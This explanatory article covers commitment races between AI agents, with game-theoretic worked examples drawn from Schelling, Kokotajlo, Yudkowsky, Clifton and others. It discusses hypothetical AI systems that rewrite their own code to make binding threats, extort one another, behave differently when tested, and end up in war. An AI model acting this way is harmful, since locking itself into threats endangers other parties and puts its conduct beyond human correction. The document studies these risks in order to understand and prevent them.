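# Commitment races between AI agents and the structure of their values

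## What is a commitment race?

A commitment race is a situation in which each of several bargainers gains by binding itself to a demand before it learns what the others have committed to, even though all of them would do better if they all waited. A commitment here is any step that makes it impossible for an agent to depart later from a stated course, or that penalizes the agent for doing so. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause, a vow made in front of people whose respect matters, and code that its owner can no longer change. Whoever commits first leaves the other side a choice between giving way and getting nothing. If two sides commit without knowing about each other's commitments, and their demands are incompatible, neither can give way, so they reach no agreement and in bad cases they fight.

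Economists have studied commitment as a bargaining tactic since the 1950s, but the worry about commitment races between AI systems is much newer. Kokotajlo (2019) set out the usual version of this worry in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on an AI safety research website. He argued that agents that choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in these races, and that the AI systems people are trying to build might be agents of this kind. Few people have directly tested whether agents with fixed rules, several values, or a willingness to settle for a good enough outcome would do any better.

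In a commitment race, AI agents compete over the terms they will get from one another. The phrase can be confused with the race to build AI, in which companies and states compete to have the more capable system sooner. Greater capability does not guarantee a win in a commitment race, and an agent that knows less can come out ahead.

### Bargaining by giving up options

Most bargains have a range of possible terms that both sides prefer to no deal. Each side's disagreement outcome is what it gets without a deal, which is also the least it would knowingly accept. Within the range, better terms for one side are worse for the other. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that logic does little to settle the terms, because wherever the two sides stand, at least one would still concede a little more to save the deal, and the other knows it. He thought the concessions often stop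 because one side makes "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" as a tactic.

His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Merely saying that he will go no higher convinces nobody, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, because he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller must take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains the advantage by penalizing himself for paying more.

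The bet helps the buyer only if the seller sees it and believes that it binds. Even then, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with no forfeit to collect. If the other side can reach someone with the power to cancel a commitment, the bargaining shifts to that person.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of bargaining by binding oneself in graduate school, while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he watched people do it. Union leaders, for example, stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted a lower figure. A government sends negotiators bound by a statute that the legislature will not reconvene in time to change.

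A threat, in Schelling's strict sense, needs a commitment behind it. Someone who says he will fight back if attacked, and would do so anyway, is only describing his incentives. A commitment is needed when the threatener would not want to carry out the threat, before the event or after it, such as ramming a car that does not yield or calling a ruinous strike over a few cents. He gains if the other side believes him and loses only if it does not, so he has a reason to bind himself to an act he would hate to perform. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can release the promiser from it, and bargainers need one whenever a deal leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Binding promises can be hard to make. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

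Schelling then set the practical difficulties aside by imagining a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everyone knows it. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already committed to $19,000 in the same way. He next supposed that the two sides bargain by letter, so that an offer binds when it is signed but reaches the other side only later. If both sign incompatible offers before either reads the other's, there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

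Schelling was describing a commitment race, though not by that name, sixty-three years before Kokotajlo's post. He pointed out that being unreachable by post, and known to be, is then an advantage, because the other side cannot deter an unreachable person from signing by telling him that it has already signed. He also noted that people who realise the letters may cross will hesitate to sign. Once two commitments have crossed, both sides would like to undo them, but they prefer different ways of doing so and may fail to undo them at all.

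### Chicken and the Nash demand game

Game theory describes these stories in common terms. An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium when each agent's action is a best response to the others', so no agent has a reason to switch. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling with pushing the field toward this way of analysing conflict. Much of the theory of the 1950s had assumed that people could bind themselves to any promise or threat they liked, which ignores how hard it is to make one binding.

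Chicken is the standard game for the problem. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. Swerving together is tolerable, swerving alone is humiliating, and if neither swerves they crash. Each driver's best response is to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. There are therefore two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and the rules of the game don't determine which one occurs. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* describes a version in which player A rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. A can now only go straight, so the two are in effect playing a new game, and in its equilibrium B swerves. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same time, neither can swerve and they crash.

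In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a divisible sum. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get the disagreement outcome, which is usually nothing. If the sum is 10, demands of 5 and 5 are an equilibrium, because a player that asked for more would get nothing and one that asked for less would receive less. By the same reasoning, 7 and 3 is an equilibrium, as are 9 and 1 and every other way of dividing the whole 10.

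Something outside the game, such as a shared idea of who owns what, often decides between these equilibria. Myerson gives the example of two people who may each claim or leave an asset worth *V*. If both claim it, they fight and each loses *c*. If both understand whose it is, one claims, the other defers, and nobody fights. Without that understanding, there is another equilibrium in which each claims at random with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). With Myerson's suggested values of *V* = 99 and *c* = 1, each person claims 99% of the time, they fight about 98% of the time, and each has an expected gain of zero.

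### Dividing ten

A commitment race can be shown as a four-cell table that combines Chicken and the demand game. The numbers from here on are made up for illustration. Two agents, A and B, have 10 to divide, and each can either commit to demanding 7 or wait. If both wait, they negotiate and take 5 each. If only one commits, the other takes the remaining 3, because 3 is better than nothing. If both commit, their demands add up to 14 and both get 0.

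| A's payoff, B's payoff | B waits | B commits to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A commits to 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of set-up a commitment game. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the general form, in which each agent first makes a commitment and then plays the underlying game. In some versions, including this one, an agent may decline to commit. Commitments in these games can do good as well as harm, since an agent that rules out one of its own threats can encourage the others to cooperate, which can lead to a better equilibrium. The harm in the table comes from its particular payoffs.

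The game is stable only when one agent commits and the other waits. If B is going to wait, A does better by committing, which gets it 7 instead of 5. If B is going to commit, A would rather wait and get 3 than commit and get 0. If the agents knew which of them would commit, they would avoid a clash and split the whole sum 7 to 3, though the agent with 3 would have a grievance.

The trouble comes when neither agent knows what the other will do. Suppose the two are alike, decide separately, and each commits with probability *p*. An agent that commits gets 7 if the other waits and 0 if the other also commits, so it expects 7(1 − *p*). An agent that waits expects 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 5 − 2*p*. An agent has reason to choose at random only if both options have the same expected payoff. Setting 7 − 7*p* equal to 5 − 2*p* gives *p* = 2/5, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. Both agents then commit,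 and clash, 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5). Exactly one commits 48% of the time, and both wait the remaining 36%. Each agent expects 7 × 3/5 = 4.2, compared with the 5 it would get if both waited.

Clashes destroy 1.6 of the 10 units on average, so the race leaves each agent 0.8 units worse off. Neither agent is malicious or has misjudged the odds. Both would be richer if some outside force took away their power to commit.

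For any demand *d* between 5 and 10, with 10 − *d* left over for a lone waiter, the same steps show that each agent commits with probability *p* = (*d* − 5)/5. At a demand of 6, the agents clash only 4% of the time and each expects 4.8. At a demand of 9, each agent commits with probability 4/5, they clash 64% of the time, and each expects 1.8. Larger demands make agents more likely to commit, because an agent that stands to get only 1 by waiting has little to lose by committing too. These figures are a benchmark rather than a forecast, since they assume that both agents know every payoff, correctly estimate each other's probability of committing, and have only one demand to choose from.

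### First in the order of learning

Kokotajlo asked which agents would end up in this position, and how. He had in mind consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore how their options came about, including whether someone's earlier malice produced them. Such an agent gives way to a commitment it has learned of if doing so has better expected consequences, and makes its own commitments if others will give way. *The Commitment Races problem* therefore calls these agents cowards and bullies. The agent that commits earlier can then largely steer the one that commits later.

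"Earlier" here refers to the order in which an agent learns of the other's commitments and makes its own, not to calendar time. Each agent has its own timeline of learning about the other, and at any point it responds to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose A works out in 2030 that B, a system nobody will switch on until 2035, will insist on 7. If A plans around that and settles for 3, B's commitment came first, even though B was not yet running, because A learned of it before making its own.

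So learning can leave an agent worse off, as the base example shows. When A and B choose in ignorance of each other, each expects 4.2. If B can read A's choice before making its own, and A knows this, A is certain to commit, because B will see the commitment and take 3. That is 1.2 less than B expected without the information. Schelling's correspondent had the same problem if everyone knew that he collected his post. If B reads A's choice in secret, A still commits with probability 2/5. B waits when it sees a commitment and commits when it sees none, so it expects 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 × 7 = 5.4, which is 1.2 more than it expected without the information.

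An agent in this position may want to stop thinking. Kokotajlo grants that it would weigh the incentive to commit first against the value of learning more. But he claims that this incentive leads each agent to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, so agents that would all benefit from more thought before doing anything drastic take drastic action early. An agent that commits early may commit to something foolish.

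His example has two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's. Both think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

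A small example, not from Kokotajlo's post, illustrates the disagreement. If two identical agents divide 10, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 5 each. If B has no use for anything beyond 5, the Nash solution is still 5 each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, about 6.7 against 3.3, because A could have hoped for 10 and B only for 5. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, each is sure that its demand is fair, but together they demand 11.7 out of 10.

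Kokotajlo labelled his claims "weakly held" and concluded that he was not certain commitment races are a big problem. In 2020 he added that he now thought they were among the most important things to be thinking about, but he did not remove that conclusion. He also considers the objection that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be incapable of hurting anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

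In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) dismissed the problem more boldly. It proposed that an agent resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, though the proposal might still keep a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster if both sides do race. The base example suggests why refusing to look cannot be the whole answer. Refusing saves B from being stuck with 3, but if both agents refuse, they are back in mutual ignorance, where they clash 16% of the time.

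### Where the idea came from

In his post, Kokotajlo says that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016 (later corrected to 2009), and he credits Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with having already described a particularly dangerous form of it.

The 2009 discussions took place online among people interested in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. They noticed that when two agents try to predict each other and one has too little computing power to do so, the other has to adapt to it, and the less powerful agent may win. Some thought this was a sign that the theory was wrong, since a rational agent should never regret knowing more. Some also argued that if both agents want to go first, probably neither can. Others gave examples of games in which going second is plainly better. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody wants to reveal their move early,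 and a general would like to know the enemy's plan while hiding his own. Going first is an advantage only in games like Chicken, where the side that learns of the other's commitment does best to give way.

By 2016 the discussion had moved closer to AI design. Garrabrant had described an agent that, early on and with little computation, picks the policy its later and more powerful self will follow, which is one version of what decision theorists call an updateless agent. Wei Dai pointed out that somebody has to decide how long the early self gets to think. It may choose terribly if it has too little time, but if it has too much, it will have learned of other agents' commitments and will lose to them. He warned that with several AI builders, each would have a reason to shorten the thinking time so that its own system could commit faster. Here the commitment race does overlap with the race to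 build AI, although the builders would be competing over how little their systems think before binding themselves.

Demski described the order of moves in terms of logical time. An agent that predicts another's choice is later in logical time than that choice, even if it acts first. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, which is a disadvantage in Chicken. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, which cites Demski's argument, connects the game to blackmail between AI systems, on the grounds that an agent that thinks it can win a contest like Chicken will be tempted to start one.

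### Why software might commit more easily than people

Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. They can bet, swear oaths and stake their reputations, but most of these devices are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. He argued that if everyone recognized "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, bargaining theory would reduce to game strategy and the mechanics of communication. Software agents may be much closer to having such a device than people are.

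The most obvious reason AI agents could bind themselves more easily than people is that a program can change its own code, or someone else can change it. A person who swears revenge may later calm down, but an AI system that has altered its own code so that it will retaliate will do so if the change works and nobody reverses it. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to make the threat binding. He adds that software's commitments should also be easier to make credible. People can't see each other's resolve, but a program could in principle let its counterpart read its code, or provide a copy of itself for the counterpart to run and question until satisfied about which commitments are in place.

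Copying could also raise the stakes of each bargain for an AI system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that AI systems can be easily duplicated, so millions of instances may share one costly round of training. Schelling had noted that a union that deals with many employers can stake its reputation in each negotiation, because a concession in one would weaken it in the others. Similarly, a system that runs in a million copies would have a reputation to protect in every bargain, and its counterparts would know it.

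The ability to commit also has benefits. An agent that can bind itself to a threat can usually bind itself to a promise too, and Hammond and colleagues worry as much about too little commitment as about too much. Agents that cannot make credible commitments or build trust or reputations miss out on gains that both could have had. Their list of dangers also includes extortion, rigidity and mistaken commitments. The research directions they suggest therefore range from letting agents simulate and inspect one another to limiting agents' power to commit.

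Verification is the weakest part of committing by sharing code. An agent that receives a copy of its counterpart has to know that the copy is the true one and not a harmless one made for show. Much of the theory about programs that read each other's code assumes that the code is genuine. A trusted third party could host the system and vouch for it, but then both sides have to rely on the host. A copy under test might also notice the test and change its behaviour. Sharing code is itself dangerous, since the reader may find weaknesses to exploit. Even a genuine copy would not settle everything, because the behaviour of a present-day language model depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a commitment off them as one reads a clause in a contract. And if the operator can restore last week's version, the other side can try to buy off the operator, like the third party who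 holds the bet in Schelling's example.

These obstacles are not reassuring, because software may become able to bind itself long before it can prove that it has done so. In the base example, when one agent makes a commitment that the other can see before choosing, they split the sum 7 to 3 and avoid a clash. If the commitment is just as binding but the other agent cannot confirm it, each agent chooses without knowing the other's choice, and they destroy the whole sum 16% of the time.

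## Why would agents that weigh only consequences be drawn into a race?

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that consequentialists, in his narrow sense, are bullies and cowards, meaning that they make threats when they expect to benefit and give in to credible threats from others. The first of two such agents to commit can therefore largely dictate terms, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has done.

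Kokotajlo argued this in prose, without a formal model. Each step of the argument depends on conditions that he mentions only briefly, and some of them have little to do with consequentialism.

### Giving way

The easiest claim to defend is that consequentialists give way to threats. In *Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022), a mugger asks the philosopher Jeremy Bentham for £10. Bentham, an act utilitarian, thinks he should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and he declines because he would put the money to better use. The mugger then vows to cut off his own finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger is a deontologist, someone who follows moral rules whatever the results, and his rule is to keep his word. When Bentham asks why he would promise such a thing, the mugger answers that "what happened happened". A finger matters more than £10, so by Bentham's own standard he should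 pay. Bentham worries about encouraging copycats, but he hands over the money after the mugger offers to keep the payment secret and increases the threat to two fingers.

A selfish agent would not care about the mugger's fingers, but a threat to something it did care about would work the same way. In the base example, B faces a binding demand for 7, compares 3 with nothing, and takes 3. A cannot push B below what B would get by refusing, so how much A can extract depends on how much harm A can do.

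Kokotajlo makes a large exception for concern about reputation, which he thinks decides most ordinary cases, where the stakes are low. For example, a consequentialist will not give its lunch money to a school bully if it expects that doing so will lead to more bullying.

An illustrative calculation shows how likely future bargains must be for B to gain by refusing a threat to protect its reputation. Suppose that after each bargain over how to split 10 units, there is a probability *δ* of another, with counterparts who know how B has behaved. If B gives way, everyone demands 7 and B gets 3 each time, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *δ*). If B refuses once, it gets nothing in that round but 5 in every later one, for an expected total of 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Refusing is better if *δ* is above 60%. If the threatener can also inflict a loss of 20 on B for refusing, *δ* must be above 92%.

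Repeated play can help the threatener too. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that if players care enough about the future, almost any division that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can last. For example, A and B could keep splitting 10 into 7 for A and 3 for B if both expect that, should B ever ask for more, each will demand the whole 10 in every later round. Neither would then gain by demanding less, because the other's demand would use up the whole sum. The same expectations with the roles reversed would support 3 for A and 7 for B. Kokotajlo cited the theorem when he claimed that the first to commit can win even where reputation matters. He later explained that he had not meant it as a proof. The theorem doesn't prove his claim, because it shows that a lopsided division can last but not who will get the larger share.

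He also expects reputation to restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. Their threats could be more devastating, some of them would be hard to retaliate against, and an AI system might not believe that other powerful agents are waiting to exploit any weakness. The last reason applies better to a single dominant system than to one with a million copies that bargain every day.

Agents that give in to threats may still rarely face them if someone else stops those who make them. Kokotajlo has since pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments stamp it out. His argument is about agents with no such authority above them.

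### Making threats that bind

A consequentialist has no scruples about making threats, but it makes them only when it expects to gain from them. Suppose A can openly commit to demanding 7, and some fraction of the agents it might meet would rather take nothing than 3. If that fraction is above 2/7, A expects less from committing than the 5 it could get by negotiating. A consequentialist therefore has less reason to make threats among stubborn agents than among other consequentialists.

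An agent that chooses by expected consequences at every moment yields to threats, but the same trait makes its own threats empty. Carrying out a failed threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so such an agent won't do it. Suppose A demands 7, and B refuses and offers 5. If A is still free to choose, it will take 5, and if B knows this, B has no reason to give in.

To threaten effectively, A therefore needs some way to bind itself. Gustafsson's mugger at first needs only his rule about keeping promises. Bentham later decides to ignore any harm that people can still avoid for themselves, which would let him refuse. So the mugger makes an unalterable arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the finger whatever the mugger then wants. An AI system might bind itself by rewriting its code. Without some way to bind themselves, two agents that weigh only consequences would negotiate instead.

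An agent that has bound itself no longer chooses by consequences on that one matter. It made the commitment because it weighed consequences, but a fixed rule now stops it from backing out. If its designers had given it the same rule from the start, it could end up in the same clash without racing.

### Binding early

It is less obvious that consequentialists would hurry to commit, since weighing consequences does not in itself make an agent impatient. One objection to the post was that commitments sacrifice valuable flexibility, and a good forecaster knows the limits of its forecasts. On this view, an agent that really could bind itself would be far more hesitant to do so than a person taking an oath.

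Kokotajlo replied that the balance each agent strikes between haste and caution is still bad for the group. His post compares the situation to the centipede game, in which a pot grows as two players take turns. On each turn, a player can pass or take the larger share of the pot, which ends the game. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does, and in the standard analysis the first player takes it on the first turn.

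The base example shows how much risk an agent might accept. Suppose A can commit to 7 now, with some chance that it has misjudged the situation and will get nothing, or it can think for longer and remove that risk. If A is sure that B will not commit in the meantime, it has no reason to hurry. But if A is sure that B will commit first, waiting is worth only 3, so A does better to commit now as long as the chance of a blunder is below 4/7. At a chance of one half, A would accept even odds of getting nothing to raise its expected share from 3 to 3.5. The hurry comes from fear that the other agent will commit first, so both agents would have time to think if each could be sure the other was waiting.

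### Three properties under one name

Kokotajlo's consequentialist cares only about outcomes, always picks the option with the best expected outcome, and ignores how its options arose. An agent can have some of these properties without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One is that an act's rightness depends only on consequences, and another is that it depends on which consequences are best, rather than merely satisfactory.

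An agent that cares only about outcomes can still value an outcome partly for how it relates to the past. Some consequentialists think a world with a crime and its punishment is better than a world with the crime alone, because it contains more justice. Others consider what people deserve when judging which outcome is best. An agent with values like these could count a deal as worse because the other side got it through extortion.

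Suppose B counts any extorted deal as 4 units worse than its face value. Taking 3 under threat is then worth −1 to B, while refusing is worth 0. B refuses, even though it cares only about outcomes and always picks the best one. A will demand slightly less than 6 if it knows this before it commits, but the two will clash if it finds out afterwards.

Kokotajlo's definition of a consequentialist excludes agents like this B. He wanted to avoid a definition so loose that it covers everybody because "obeying the moral law" counts as a consequence. His worry is fair, since several philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be recast as a form of consequentialism. But his definition makes the claim about giving way depend mainly on agents ignoring the past. The claim requires very little maximising, since B only has to prefer 3 to nothing, and an agent content with anything above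 2 would also accept 3.

Making threats depends on different properties. An agent content with 5 has no motive to try for 7, so a bully has to be a maximiser or close to one. It must also have no rule against threats, which follows if it cares only about outcomes. Whether it ignores other agents' past behaviour makes little difference. None of these three properties enables an agent to bind itself, and an agent that can't bind itself can't control another by committing first.

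A designer who changed only one property might therefore solve only part of the problem. An agent that resents extortion but otherwise maximises would stop giving in to threats but would still make them whenever it expected to gain from them. Two such agents could clash more often than two of Kokotajlo's consequentialists, because neither would back down after learning of the other's demand.

### Would a rational agent race at all?

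Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long written about decision theory, rejected this picture in a reply to Kokotajlo. He argued that commitment races happen only between agents that in some sense act like idiots when they meet someone who appears to be committed. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 is no better than asking for $5, and committing sooner does not help.

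Under the same policy, B accepts any demand *d* above 5 with a probability just under 5/*d*, so in the base example it would accept A's demand for 7 about 71% of the time. If A foresees this, it asks for 5 and both do well. If A has already bound itself to 7, B gets about 2.1 on average (5/7 × 3) by following the policy, but would get 3 by accepting the demand outright. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would then abandon the policy, and if others know this, the policy does not protect it. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes such a problem as a series of choices that serves an agent badly although each choice seems well suited to its concerns.

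Kokotajlo agreed, and said this was why he had limited his claim to consequentialists. By Kokotajlo's definition, Yudkowsky's reasoning is not consequentialist. Kokotajlo thought that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases safely, but he was less sure that people will build such agents. Most experts asked today to define rationality would give a standard theory in which an agent chooses the best response to what it believes about the other agents. This approach works well for an agent on its own and in many settings with other agents. An AI system might adopt it early and already be in a race by the time it could make itself wiser.

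The dispute is therefore partly about words. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both think that an agent that best-responds to every commitment invites exploitation, and would prefer an agent that doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks rationality requires this better policy, while Kokotajlo doesn't consider it consequentialist. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests calling decision theories like Yudkowsky's, many of them developed on the online forum LessWrong, "commitment theory", since it may be a mistake to treat them as rivals to the standard theories.

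The better policy may not end the race among agents clever enough to use it, and a new name would not settle the question. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general decision method. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic structural problem he could not resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

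DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) disputes the idea that an agent can escape the problem by committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This works if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other side best-responds to it, but DiGiovanni thinks neither is safe to assume. An agent with a fair policy refuses to adapt to the other side because it does not want to be exploited, and the other side may refuse for the same reason. Even two capable agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently or have learned from different counterparts. Still, he expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones.

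In the earlier example of two rival standards of fairness, A thought its fair share was about 6.7 and B thought it was 5. Under Yudkowsky's policy, B would accept A's demand just under 75% of the time. That is far better than a certain clash, but slightly more than a quarter of such bargains would still fail, even though both agents were sincere about fairness. Another participant in the discussion added that A could find out what B considers fair and punish B according to how far that was from A's own view. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently smart agents not to create such incentives for each other. His critic agreed that they might avoid this, but saw no reason to think it likely.

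### Why rational agents fight

It is puzzling that rational agents would ever fight when they would all have preferred some other outcome. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton offers three main explanations of why this might happen between agents that maximise expected utility, which weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.

The agents may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight. A country might attack because it believes its opponent will probably surrender, and find out too late that it was wrong. If both sides could prove how strong and determined they were, they could settle peacefully, but each may have reasons to hide this information.

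They may also be unable to commit to peace. A country that is about to become much stronger might want to promise not to exploit its neighbour, but if it cannot make the promise binding, the neighbour may attack while it still can. Two countries might also agree to draw lots for a holy site, but the loser would then have no reason to honour the result.

Clifton's remaining explanation is miscoordination, which includes commitment races. Each agent could play its part in a peaceful outcome, but they fail to settle on the same one. Suppose that in the base example each agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will commit. Committing then has an expected value of 4.9 and waiting 4.4, so both commit and both get nothing. This happens even though both know all the payoffs and can make binding promises. Each makes the best choice given its beliefs, and DiGiovanni stresses that such choices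 can still turn out badly for everyone.

Clifton builds on James Fearon's 1995 work, which set out the best-known rationalist explanations for war. Fearon left out miscoordination because he assumed that the parties would find an efficient equilibrium if one existed. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs, which does not guarantee any equilibrium. He argues informally that these three causes cover all but a few implausible cases, which he includes in a fuller list.

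AI systems could not escape a commitment race just by making their commitments more credible. Credible commitments help agents who want the same outcome but cannot trust each other to bring it about, because each can promise to cooperate if the other does. In a bargain, the agents want different outcomes, so they have reason to make commitments that conflict. Either agent could avoid a clash by waiting to see the other's demand, but it would then lose the chance to influence that demand. If both commit without waiting, greater credibility does not make their commitments any safer.

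An extension of the base example shows this, again with made-up assumptions. Let each attempt to commit succeed with probability *c*, and let an agent whose attempt fails go back to negotiating. If both agents try, they clash only if both succeed, and each expects 5(1 − *c*²). An agent that waits while the other tries expects 5 − 2*c*. If *c* is below 2/5, trying is better whatever the other does, so both try and clash with probability *c*². If *c* is above 2/5, each agent tries with probability 2/(5*c*) in the mixed equilibrium, so the chance of a clash is 4/25 for any such *c*. As commitments become more reliable, the rate of clashes therefore rises from zero to 16% and stays there.

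Clifton warns that greater credibility could make even the other kinds of conflict worse before making them better, because agents that can make believable threats may make more of them. He reports that some internal game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, supports this. Internal modelling is weaker evidence than a published result.

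## Do rules against being exploited protect an agent?

An agent that gives in to threats attracts them, so an obvious fix is to build an agent that never gives in. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such an agent in 1984 and called it a threat-ignorer. He imagined two people on an island who can see each other's characters perfectly. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats even when that harms him too, and uses this to make the other work for him. If the worker can visibly become someone who ignores threats, the man with the bomb gains nothing by threatening him again, and the slavery ends.

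In the second half of the story, the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The worker refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the worker to acquire the disposition, but irrational to act on it over the coconut. The rule had protected the worker by deterring the other man, but following it after the threat was made led to his death. Proposals to give AI systems a similar rule face the same difficulty.

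### A maximiser with one exception

Kokotajlo sketched such a proposal in a later discussion of his post. He started with an ordinary agent that maximises expected utility and added a nearly absolute rule against being exploited. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, would estimate how exploitative each situation is that the agent imagines while planning, and the agent would refuse any action that scored too high. In the base example, B would imagine accepting 3 under A's binding demand for 7, the classifier would flag it, and B would refuse although 3 is better than nothing. The classifier should allow the same 3 if A had done most of the work, so it has to consider how an option came about, which Kokotajlo's consequentialist ignores.

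He also considered giving exploitation a huge negative utility, and suspected that this might have the same effect. But the two designs can lead to different behavior. Suppose an agent counts exploitation as a loss of 1,000. It would give up a bargain worth 10 to avoid a 2% chance of being exploited, and it might attack a possible exploiter first. A veto on the agent's own actions gives it neither motive, because it can always comply by refusing.

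An adversary could fool the classifier by searching for exploitative offers that it does not flag. For example, A might disguise a 7–3 split as an even one with fees attached. Kokotajlo thought this might not be a hard problem. An opponent that is far more intelligent, or that can simulate the agent in detail and test offers by brute force, would probably win anyway. The classifier could also treat any offer found by such a search as exploitation, so the agent would be exposed only if it did not know about the simulation. He suggested that the agent could revise its idea of exploitation through moral reasoning, as long as it also applied the classifier to that reasoning, so that nobody could argue it out of its defences. However, any blind spot in the classifier might remain when it checks a revision.

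An oversensitive classifier also harms B, by rejecting fair offers. If it rejects one in ten fair offers of 5, B loses an average of 0.5 per fair offer. That is a quarter of the 2 units B gains each time its rule turns a demand for 7 into an even split.

### Constrained maximisers and absolute constraints

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a kind of restraint is in an agent's own interest. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition, because this brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with them. Gauthier called an agent with this disposition a constrained maximiser. It keeps to a beneficial and roughly fair joint plan, even when it could gain by cheating, provided it expects to do better than if everyone pursued their own interests separately. If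 it expects the other side to cheat, it goes back to ordinary maximising.

That fallback protects the agent from cheats but not from threats, since an ordinary maximiser that meets a binding demand for 7 accepts the remaining 3. Gauthier therefore needed a separate ban on threats, under which bargainers may not improve their own position by worsening anyone else's. He also argued that a maximiser would not carry out its threats. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Gauthier elsewhere lets agents bind themselves to acts that do not maximise their utility, so they could bind themselves to threats too. He prefers Gauthier's other argument, that threats are bad for both sides and rational agents might all renounce them in advance. But he does not see why they would settle on Gauthier's particular ban, since a strong party can commit to bargaining only from a coerced starting point, just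 as a weak party can commit to refusing one.

Carlsmith also notes that constrained maximisers restrain themselves only towards agents worth cooperating with. In his example, two egoists called Big and Little can each create either one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. He would get only two from cooperating, so Gauthier's theory permits him to burn Little. Someone who cannot spot a liar is in a similar position to Little, because others can pretend to be constrained and then cheat. Carlsmith worries that advanced AI systems may one day be to people what Big is to Little, and that people are fooling themselves if they expect such systems to become cooperative once they are clever enough.

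*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) formally models a rule that no amount of benefit can outweigh. Each option gets one score for its expected breach of duty and another for its expected value. The agent chooses by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. Applied strictly, this would paralyse the agent, since almost every act carries some tiny risk of breaching a duty. The model therefore rounds the first score, so that small expected breaches count as zero and the agent chooses among those options by expected value.

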